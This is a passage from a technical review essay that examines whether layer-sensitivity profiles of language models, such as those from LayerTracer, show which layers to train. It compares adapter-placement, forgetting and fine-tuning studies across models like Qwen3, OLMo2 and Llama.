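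They also report a standard deviation of zero over five repetitions. Each repetition evaluated the same trained models, which always output their most probable token, so the results had to be identical. To learn how much the scores vary by chance, the researchers would have to repeat the training, with the data in a different order each time.

In the main analysis, they computed JS from only the ten most probable tokens. The pattern over depth was similar when they used the top 50, which reasonably addresses the concern that a short list hides part of the shift. But they used the same disturbance and relative measure both times, so this check doesn't address the problems with those.

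A further check concerns the choice of the midpoint. Write LS for the normalised ΔJS of a layer and TP for its normalised ratio. For a model split after layer b, the researchers computed

S(b) = mean LS of layers 1 to b − mean LS of the rest + mean TP of the rest − mean TP of layers 1 to b

A positive score means that the trained part has the higher sensitivity, the frozen part has the higher target-token ratio, or one of these differences outweighs the other. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.004 when split after layer 9, 0.138 after layer 14 and 0.392 after layer 19. Wu and colleagues take the positive values as evidence that their rule doesn't depend on the exact midpoint.

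However, they computed these scores from the profile and did not train a model at the other split points. The check therefore assumes that layers with high LS are good to train and layers with high TP are good to freeze, which is what it was meant to test. The scores are also small. S could be as high as 2 if both measures run from 0 to 1, so the two halves of the network barely differ on average at the midpoint. The score was highest for the split after layer 19, so by this measure, training about two thirds of the layers would be better than training half.

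The last piece of evidence comes from two hybrid models with 550 million parameters each, half made of Qwen3 layers and half of Nemotron layers. The hybrid with Qwen3 layers in the deep half scored 20.19 per cent on C-Eval by generation and 29.73 by likelihood. The hybrid with the order reversed scored 16.45 and 25.49. On CMMLU, the scores were 20.80 and 28.30 with the Qwen3 layers in the deep half, and 16.89 and 24.64 with the order reversed. Generation scores this far below 25 per cent suggest that both hybrids often failed to write any of the four options.

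In the hybrid with deep Qwen3 layers, Wu and colleagues trained the shallow Nemotron half and froze the Qwen3 half. They describe the other hybrid inconsistently, saying in one place that they trained its shallow Qwen3 layers and in another that they trained its deep half. Either way, the two hybrids differ in the order of their layer types as well as in their training, so we can't tell from their scores whether training shallow layers is better in itself.

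### From disturbance to learning

The experiment gives weak evidence that training the shallow half did less harm than two alternatives, in one small model on one collection of text. It gives even less evidence that the profile was a good guide to which layers to train. The April profile of Qwen3-0.6B pointed to the middle layers, but the experiment included no copy with only the middle layers trained, and none with 14 randomly chosen layers trained.

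The argument also assumes that a layer sensitive to disturbance will learn well. Suppose training changes the weights of one layer by a small amount Δ. Then, approximately,

fall in the loss on the new text = g · Δ

shift in the model's existing predictions (KL) = ½ Δ · F · Δ

Here g describes how quickly the loss on the new text falls as the weights change, and F, the Fisher information, describes how strongly the model's existing predictions respond to those changes. Both matter when choosing a layer, because training a good layer lowers the loss a lot while changing the existing predictions only a little.

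Suppose two layers have one weight each, and F is 10 for layer A and 1 for layer B. Changing the weight by 0.1 shifts the existing predictions by 0.05 nats in A and 0.005 in B, so A is more sensitive. If g is 1 for both, that change lowers the new loss by 0.1 in either layer, and B is the better choice because it disturbs the existing predictions less. But if g is only 0.05 for B and still 1 for A, B's weight would have to change by 2 to lower the new loss by the same amount. That would shift the existing predictions by 2 nats, so A would be a much better choice.

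A sensitivity profile provides at best some information about F. It provides none about g, because the new text isn't used to measure the profile. Two teams using the same model and test prompts would get the same profile even if one wanted to teach the model Chinese law and the other Python. LayerTracer's profiles are even less direct evidence, because its disturbances change the model's hidden states or attention outputs, not its weights.

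*ADEPT* (2025), which presents a method for continued pre-training, gives the opposite advice based on a similar profile. It ranks the lower layers of four models as the most important, though importance also rises at the second-to-last layer. It therefore recommends adding layers for new knowledge in the deep part of the network, where interventions do less damage.

Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) tested the connection more directly in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* They measured each layer's "necessity", the rise in loss when they bypassed it, and its "plasticity", how much fine-tuning changed its weights. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3-0.6B, the rankings of layers by necessity and by plasticity were negatively correlated, with the early layers the most necessary and the late layers changing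 the most. The correlation stayed negative when they left out the first layer, and when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA adapters. It was close to zero in models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

On this evidence, the layers whose removal does the most damage are generally not the ones that training changes most. This contradicts the May paper, which inferred plasticity from sensitivity. But a large change in the weights isn't necessarily useful. Abbes and colleagues also trained models on one task and then another, training only the six most plastic or the six least plastic layers both times. In the transformers, training the most plastic layers caused significantly more forgetting of the first task.

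This second result partly supports LayerTracer, because the most plastic layers tended to be the deep ones that Wu and colleagues advise freezing. Abbes and colleagues themselves recommend placing adapters away from the early layers, or protecting those layers when a model learns several tasks in turn. The difference in forgetting may also be smaller than it looks if the least plastic layers learned less of the first task and so had less to forget.

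A similar gap appears when researchers edit single facts. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, corrupts the subject of a sentence with noise and then restores one part of the run. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best where tracing appears to locate a fact, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8 per cent. The researchers therefore had to try the edits to find out which layers worked. Replacing one fact is a much smaller change than continued pre-training, so this result is a reason for caution about LayerTracer rather than a direct test of it.

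Some evidence suggests that a sensitivity profile can help identify which layers to train. When Sia and colleagues trained one layer at a time for translation, early to middle layers gave the best results, often near the depth where attention to the examples began to matter. LayerTracer's approach depends on this kind of match between where disturbing the context has an effect and where training works well. But Sia and colleagues tested two models with 800 training sentences, and they designed the training to help a model recognise the task rather than learn new knowledge.

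The best layer to train may also depend on what the model is learning. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, found that Llama-3.1-8B learned new words best when its early layers were trained and new facts best when its late layers were trained. A profile that ignores the training goal ranks the layers the same way for both tasks, so its ranking must be wrong for at least one of them.

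Even an accurate sensitivity profile may become outdated once training begins. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, repeatedly located the components of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B that were important for a task as fine-tuning proceeded. The important connections changed considerably, even for a task on which the model was already more than 85 per cent accurate, and attention components changed much more than feed-forward ones. Whole layers may be more stable, since Nepal and colleagues found the same critical layers before and after post-training. But freezing half a network based on a single early measurement prevents that half from taking on any new role in the task.

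## Do other experiments agree on which layers to train?

Three studies from 2026 tracked how hidden states or weights changed, either during fine-tuning or when the input contained typos. They didn't measure next-token distributions at each layer, so they can't confirm or refute any particular sensitivity profile. But they do test the inference behind LayerTracer, that a map of where a model is sensitive or changeable shows which layers to train. The layers that changed most were not reliably the best ones to train, and the best ones were in different parts of the network in different experiments.

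### Change at the end, gains in the middle

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of four OLMo2 models and Mistral-7B before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions by imitating example answers. The researchers ran the same texts through both versions of each model and measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if the two sets of hidden states have the same geometry, regardless of rotation and scale.

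In OLMo2-32B, which has 64 layers, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. Similarly, fine-tuning OLMo2-13B changed the attention weight matrices about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

To test whether these late changes mattered, Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-13B. Swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU by 0.1 percentage points, and swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.2. Swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3. They acknowledge that these differences are small but report a similar trend in other models and tests.

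The stronger evidence comes from training. They divided each network into five equal segments and placed LoRA adapters in some of them, keeping the total number of trainable parameters nearly constant. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with segments numbered from the input.

| Model | Adapters in all layers | Best segments reported | Poor segment reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.19 | – | last: 0.135 |
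| OLMo2-7B | 0.28 | second: 0.375 | – |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.27 | second to fourth: 0.30 | first: 0.22 |
| OLMo2-32B | 0.29 | second and third: 0.32 | first: 0.25 |

The location of the best segment in OLMo2-7B is slightly uncertain. The paper writes it as 01000 and calls it "upper-middle", but it also calls 10000 the bottom segment and 00001 the top, which would put 01000 in the lower middle, the second fifth from the input. However, an appendix calls 10000 the top.

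The best combination also differed between models, and the researchers chose it using the same scores they report, which favours combinations that scored well by chance. The 7B, 13B and 32B models also scored almost the same with adapters in all layers, which is odd because larger models usually do much better at mathematics. Something in the training or scoring may have held them back.

A finer division of OLMo2-13B, into tenths, was tested on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements. Training only the first tenth of the layers gave an accuracy of 0.450. Accuracy rose to 0.477 for the fifth tenth and fell to 0.382 for the last. Zhao and colleagues recommend training the layers between 20 and 80 per cent of the depth, but the seventh and eighth tenths scored only 0.450 and 0.422. This test therefore gives stronger evidence against training the last 40 per cent of the layers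 than for training the whole recommended range.

They suggest that new information overwrites old information in the final layers but combines with it in the middle. To check how much the models forgot, they measured OLMo2-13B's perplexity on the text of two instruction-following tests. On one, it was 14.53 before training, 14.54 with adapters in the middle layers, 14.65 with them in the last fifth and 14.70 with them everywhere. The order fits their explanation, but the largest rise is only about 1 per cent. Such a small amount of forgetting is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly ten points in mathematics.

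### How much of the change is due to gradient size?

Layers near the output may change most because the error signal starts at the output and can weaken as it passes backwards through the network. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) tested this explanation with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models. The models ranged from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters and included a recurrent network and a state-space model as well as transformers.

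For each run, Billa recorded the hidden states for 290 fixed inputs at seven depths, before and after training. At each depth, Billa rotated one set of states to match the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining distance, which ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1.41. A straight line fitted to the seven distances has a positive slope if change tends to grow towards the output. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs with standard training methods.

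A positive slope doesn't always mean that the last layer changed most. One run trained Pythia-160M with SimCSE, a method that gives different sentences clearly different vectors. The distance was 0.13 at 10 per cent of the depth, between 1.14 and 1.18 from 40 to 90 per cent, and 0.57 at the last layer. The middle changed about twice as much as the end, but the line slopes upwards because the first value is so low.

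To remove the effect of unequal updates, Billa rescaled every layer's weight update after each training step:

ΔW′(ℓ) = 0.001 · ( ‖W(ℓ)‖ / ‖ΔW(ℓ)‖ ) · ΔW(ℓ)

Here W(ℓ) is the layer's weights, ΔW(ℓ) is the update that the training algorithm computes before rescaling, and the double bars denote length. Suppose two layers each have weights of length 50, and their updates have lengths 0.2 and 0.01. Rescaling gives both updates a length of 0.05 without changing their directions. If the late layers had changed most only because their updates were larger, the slope should now disappear.

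The result depended on the model and on what it was learning:

| Model | Next-token training, standard | Next-token training, equalised | SimCSE, standard | SimCSE, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.219 | 0.099 | 0.216 | – |
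| Pythia-1.4B | 0.174 | 0.265 | 0.323 | – |

Among the small models, the slope for next-token training remained strongest in OPT and GPT-2, where the feed-forward network receives attention's output. It weakened or vanished in CodeGen and Pythia, where attention and the feed-forward network read the same state in parallel. But the larger Pythia model had a steeper slope than the larger OPT model, so this pattern doesn't hold in general. With SimCSE training, the slope disappeared or reversed in all four small models.

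The slopes alone don't fully describe the equalised runs. In Pythia-160M, the slope was zero because the distance rose from 0.37 near the input to 0.96 at 40 per cent of the depth, then fell to 0.48 at the end. The hidden states also moved much further than in standard training, with a distance of 0.88 instead of 0.09 at 60 per cent of the depth. Billa chose the factor of 0.001 to keep the total change comparable, but in this run the control altered how much the model changed as well as where. In the equalised SimCSE runs of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, the distances were between 0.97 and 1.20 at every depth, so any slope could only be small.

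Even with these problems, the control shows that rescaling the updates can shift where the model changes most, even when the training task stays the same. A map of where a model changed therefore partly reflects how the training algorithm distributed its updates, and doesn't by itself show which layers needed to change.

Billa also tested directly whether the most changeable layers are good places for adapters, comparing adapters at those layers, at randomly chosen layers and at all layers, with the same total number of trainable parameters. When BERT-base was trained further on filling in missing words, the final loss was 2.440 with adapters in the most changeable layers, 2.305 with random layers and 2.257 with all layers. For next-token training in the state-space model Mamba-130M, the losses were 1.178, 1.180 and 1.148, respectively. In each of the six combinations of model and task, adapters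 in all layers had the lowest average loss or tied for it.

The number of layers that needed training also varied by model and task. When Billa trained only the last two of Mamba's 24 layers on next-token prediction, the loss came within 5 per cent of the loss from training every layer. BERT needed the last six of its 12 layers trained to predict missing words, and both models needed all their layers trained for SimCSE. Billa considers these results too weak to support a general recipe.

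### Comparing predictions before and after tuning

Studies that decode next-token distributions also find large differences in the late layers. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. For each layer, Zhou measured the KL divergence from the distribution decoded at that layer to the same model's final distribution. A tuned model's divergence could be larger just because its final prediction was more confident, so Zhou matched tokens on that prediction's confidence, entropy and top-two margin.

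Even after matching, the tuned models' late readouts were further from their final predictions, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 nats with the tuned lens. The JS divergence between neighbouring readouts was also higher, by 0.052. The tuned models therefore settled on their predictions later.

Part of this difference came from the chat template, the markers that show a tuned model where each speaker's turn begins. Zhou had both versions process the same continuation, written by the tuned model. Before matching on confidence, the late gap was 1.181 nats with the template and 0.549 without it. On text written by the base model, the matched gap with the template was 0.025 nats (95 per cent interval −0.183 to 0.233). The matching was less exact in that test, but the result suggests that late settling depends partly on the text.

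Zhou then moved feed-forward networks between the two versions, using overlapping windows that each covered about 40 per cent of the depth. Putting the tuned model's late networks into the base model increased the KL divergence in the last fifth of the layers by 0.34 nats. Putting in its early or middle networks lowered the divergence slightly. A random change of matched size in the late layers had almost no effect.

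The late window includes the layers where Zhou took the measurement, which gives it an advantage over the other windows. In a second run, the effect of inserting the tuned networks fell to 0.070 nats and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The reverse exchange, which put the base model's late networks into the tuned model, was more stable, lowering the divergence by 0.51 nats in the first run and 0.625 in the second.

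In a small test on Gemma, Zhou replaced these late networks in the tuned model with those of the base model. Judges preferred the intact tuned model's replies on 94.7 per cent of ordinary assistant requests. After the replacement, accuracy fell from 51.7 to 48.3 per cent on 60 MMLU questions and rose from 85.0 to 92.5 per cent on 40 reasoning problems. The late networks therefore seem to affect how the model replies more than how well it solves problems, though the accuracy tests were too small to detect moderate damage.

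*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared versions more directly, using the JS divergence between their readouts at the same layer. It examined written arithmetic at layers 7, 15 and 23 after successive stages of post-training. The readouts differed most at layer 23, just before the model wrote the digit to carry. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also used JS, to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, but only at the final output, so its measurements can't show at which layers the change occurs.

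None of these comparisons shows that the late layers are the best to train. An adapter in the middle layers could change the late layers' inputs, and therefore their readouts, without changing their weights.

### Three maps of damage from typos

Labiosa and colleagues asked which layers to train when typos, scanning errors and similar noise cause a model to fail. They measured three things at each layer:

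- Divergence: one minus the cosine similarity between the average hidden states for the clean and noisy versions of a problem.
- Patching recovery: the share of failed problems that the model solves after researchers restore the clean hidden state at that layer.
- Adapter benefit: the change in accuracy on noisy problems after training LoRA adapters in a window of about five layers.

In Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B, the two models where the patching procedure worked well enough for the researchers' main analysis, restoring a layer's hidden states tended to help less the further noise had moved them. The rank correlations between divergence and patching recovery were −0.88 and −0.72, respectively.

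These correlations are less convincing than they look. Neighbouring layers have similar values, so Labiosa and colleagues estimate that the 32 layers contain only as much information as three to five independent ones. With four independent pairs of unrelated, normally distributed values, a correlation at least as strong as −0.88, in either direction, would occur about 12 per cent of the time, and one at least as strong as −0.72 about 28 per cent. In Llama, divergence also grows with depth while patching works best near the input, and any rising curve correlates negatively with any falling one, often strongly.

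The adapter experiment is better evidence about training. The table shows the change in accuracy on noisy GSM8K problems, in percentage points, compared with using no adapter. Layers are numbered from 0, and each value is averaged over three training runs.

| Layers with adapters | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −6.4 | −4.0 |
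| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | – | −7.8 |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −2.7 | −3.4 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| All | −8.6 | −9.9 | −13.6 |

The deepest window did best in all three models, but its benefit was close to zero in two of them. Labiosa and colleagues recommend that window as a default and warn against placing adapters based on divergence or patching, because they found that adapters did the most harm in the layers these diagnostics flagged.

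The results support the default better than the warning. In Phi, patching worked best at layers 1 to 8, where adapters did only mild harm, while the worst window was layers 10 to 14. In Llama, layers 5 to 9 overlap the range where patching worked well, but training layers 10 to 14, which the researchers added in a later set of runs, lost 12.2 points. Qwen's worst window was one the researchers had predicted would be the best, based on the structure of the weights and the size of the gradients rather than on divergence or patching. In Llama, divergence was highest near the output, so a rule against training layers with high divergence would exclude the window that helped most.

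### Why might adapters do harm?

Labiosa and colleagues call their proposed mechanism "cascade disruption". Patching inserts the correct hidden state for one problem, whereas an adapter has to learn a correction that it applies to every input, including problems without typos. Every later layer then receives an altered state, so an early adapter could disrupt computations that had worked well.

They compared the original and adapted models on clean problems. The hidden states were identical before the adapted window and differed at every layer after it. The total difference was largest for the earliest windows, partly because it adds up over more layers. But accuracy fell most for the middle windows, so the total difference alone can't explain the drop.

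The training itself may also have been harmful. Adapters in all layers lowered accuracy even on clean problems, by 8.1 to 14.1 points, although the training used GSM8K solutions. Training may have replaced an effective way of writing solutions with the shorter or less suitable style of the training data, or the learning rate may have been too high. Every window of Mistral-7B lost between 4.3 and 19.4 points at the shared learning rate, but one window gained 0.13 points at a fifth of that rate. Labiosa and colleagues excluded Mistral for this reason but report no such test for the other models. If the training was harmful in general, the deepest window may have done best because adapters there had the least influence.

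The length of the answer seems to matter too, because errors have less chance to build up in a short one. On MMLU, where models only had to choose an answer, adapters made almost no difference, except at layers 10 to 14 of Phi, where they lowered the score by 1.8 points.

An earlier version of the experiment suggested that training middle layers could help. It allowed only 100 tokens per answer, so many solutions stopped before the final number and the scoring program treated them as empty. This rewarded any adapter that shortened answers. Adapters at layers 15 to 19 of Phi, trained with an extra penalty for moving the hidden states, appeared to raise accuracy by 7.3 points. When the researchers allowed 512 tokens, the same adapters lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

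In Qwen's deepest window, an apparent gain of 11.6 points became a loss of 7.5, while newly trained adapters there gained 0.3. The results of the two training procedures differed by nearly eight points at the same layers, about as much as the results for Qwen's best and worst windows in the table.

### Using sensitivity to place adapters

A more direct test of whether sensitive layers are worth training comes from Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*. They zeroed each layer's attention output and feed-forward output in separate runs of the untrained base model. A layer's score is

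I(ℓ) = average over inputs of |p(t) − a(t)| + |p(t) − f(t)|

Here t is the intact model's top token and p(t) is its probability. That probability becomes a(t) without the layer's attention output and f(t) without the layer's feed-forward output. The method, Adaptive-LoRA, trains adapters only in the layers with the highest scores. Unlike JS, the score doesn't include changes in the other tokens' probabilities, but it still measures how sensitive the next-token prediction is to a disturbance.

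In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adapters in the eight most sensitive of 28 layers gave an average accuracy of 59.1 per cent on eight commonsense tests, compared with 56.9 per cent for adapters in all layers. The gain was between 1.2 and 2.2 points in the four models with up to about three billion parameters, zero in Qwen3-8B and −0.2 points in Qwen3-32B. These figures come from one training run per arrangement, though extra runs also had positive average gains. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-3B's 1.9-point gain came from one test, PIQA, and accuracy was lower on five of the other seven.

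Zuo and colleagues also compared different sets of 12 layers in a 36-layer model, training each set on Chinese instructions and measuring perplexity. Their reported differences correspond to perplexities of about 12.3 for the most sensitive layers, 14.0 for the first 12, 15.0 for the last 12 and 16.4 for random ones. Sensitivity was therefore a useful guide in this experiment, which included the kind of comparison that LayerTracer's lacked. But perplexity was 5.75 with adapters in all 36 layers, so leaving out two thirds of the layers made perplexity much worse, an effect that did not show up in the commonsense scores.

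The best layers also depended on the training data. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers measured how much each layer contributed to the predictions after LoRA training on four sets of instructions. Only layers 0 to 2 were among the seven most important for all four sets. The top seven also included layers 10, 12 and 14 for code, and layers 17 and 23 for Chinese instructions. On average, any two of these groups of seven shared 39.5 per cent of the layers that appeared in either, compared with about 18 per cent for groups chosen at random.

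Other methods choose layers without measuring a disturbance. *Aletheia* (2026) computes gradients on the new training data and trains the half of the layers where they are largest. These gradients contain information about the new task that an ordinary sensitivity profile lacks, though gradient size was one of the measures that led Labiosa and colleagues to Qwen's worst window. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) selects half the layers by a similarity measure, and reports that this performs as well as training all of them and better than simple rules such as choosing the middle layers.

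### Different tasks, different layers

The table brings together the advice from these experiments and the ones that tested the link between sensitivity and training earlier.

| Study | Training task | Measure | Layers the results favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, April | none | JS after disturbing attention | middle |
| Wu and colleagues, May | continued pre-training on Chinese text | relative change in JS | first half |
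| Abbes and colleagues | several tasks in turn | loss after bypass; change in weights | later layers, with early ones protected |
| Sia and colleagues | translation | effect of blocking attention to examples | early to middle |
| Ramnauth and Scassellati | new words or new facts | results of training different layers | early for words, late for facts |
| Zhao and colleagues | mathematics and other tests after fine-tuning | change in hidden states and weights | middle |
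| Billa | language modelling and sentence vectors | change in hidden states | no fixed choice; all layers did best with adapters |
| Labiosa and colleagues | mathematics with noisy input | divergence, patching and adapter benefit | deepest |
| Zuo and colleagues | commonsense, mathematics and instructions | change in the top token's probability | most sensitive for each task |

Some of the disagreement may come from what the model has to learn. An adapter can change only the computation that comes after it, so a late one may be able to teach a new answer format but not improve a calculation that earlier layers perform. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) shows this in Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its state through the same layers several times. The adapter was active only in the last of four passes. At layer 6, it extended the model's reach on the test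 problems from 2.5 lines to 21.6. At layer 20, after the middle layers that perform the needed calculation, it learned the answer format but reached only 2.6 lines.

When the layer-20 adapter was active in every pass, the model reached at least 24 lines after four passes, because each next pass sent the altered state through the middle layers again. An ordinary transformer has no second pass for the same token. Middle layers that are critical for mathematics before post-training remain critical afterwards, so an adapter before them can influence a computation the model still uses. This could explain why Zhao and colleagues got poor results in mathematics from training the last fifth of the network.

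It doesn't explain why Labiosa and colleagues found that the middle layers were the worst to train, since they also used GSM8K. Their models already solved 78 to 89 per cent of the clean problems, whereas the models that Zhao and colleagues trained with adapters in all layers scored between 19 and 29 per cent. If middle layers strongly influence mathematical answers, training them could help a weak model and damage a strong one. Testing this explanation would require varying the starting accuracy of one model, because the two groups used different models and training data.

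How much the model should change also depends on the goal. Someone correcting errors caused by typos wants the model to behave as it already does on clean text, so a small intervention near the output may be safest. Teaching a new skill may mean accepting larger changes, as Billa's results with SimCSE suggest.

Continued pre-training may require yet another choice of layers. The adapter experiments used small sets of task examples and left the original weights fixed, whereas LayerTracer's experiment changed those weights and used far more text. Good results from a few middle or deep adapters therefore don't show that training the same layers could teach a model a new language or a large body of knowledge.
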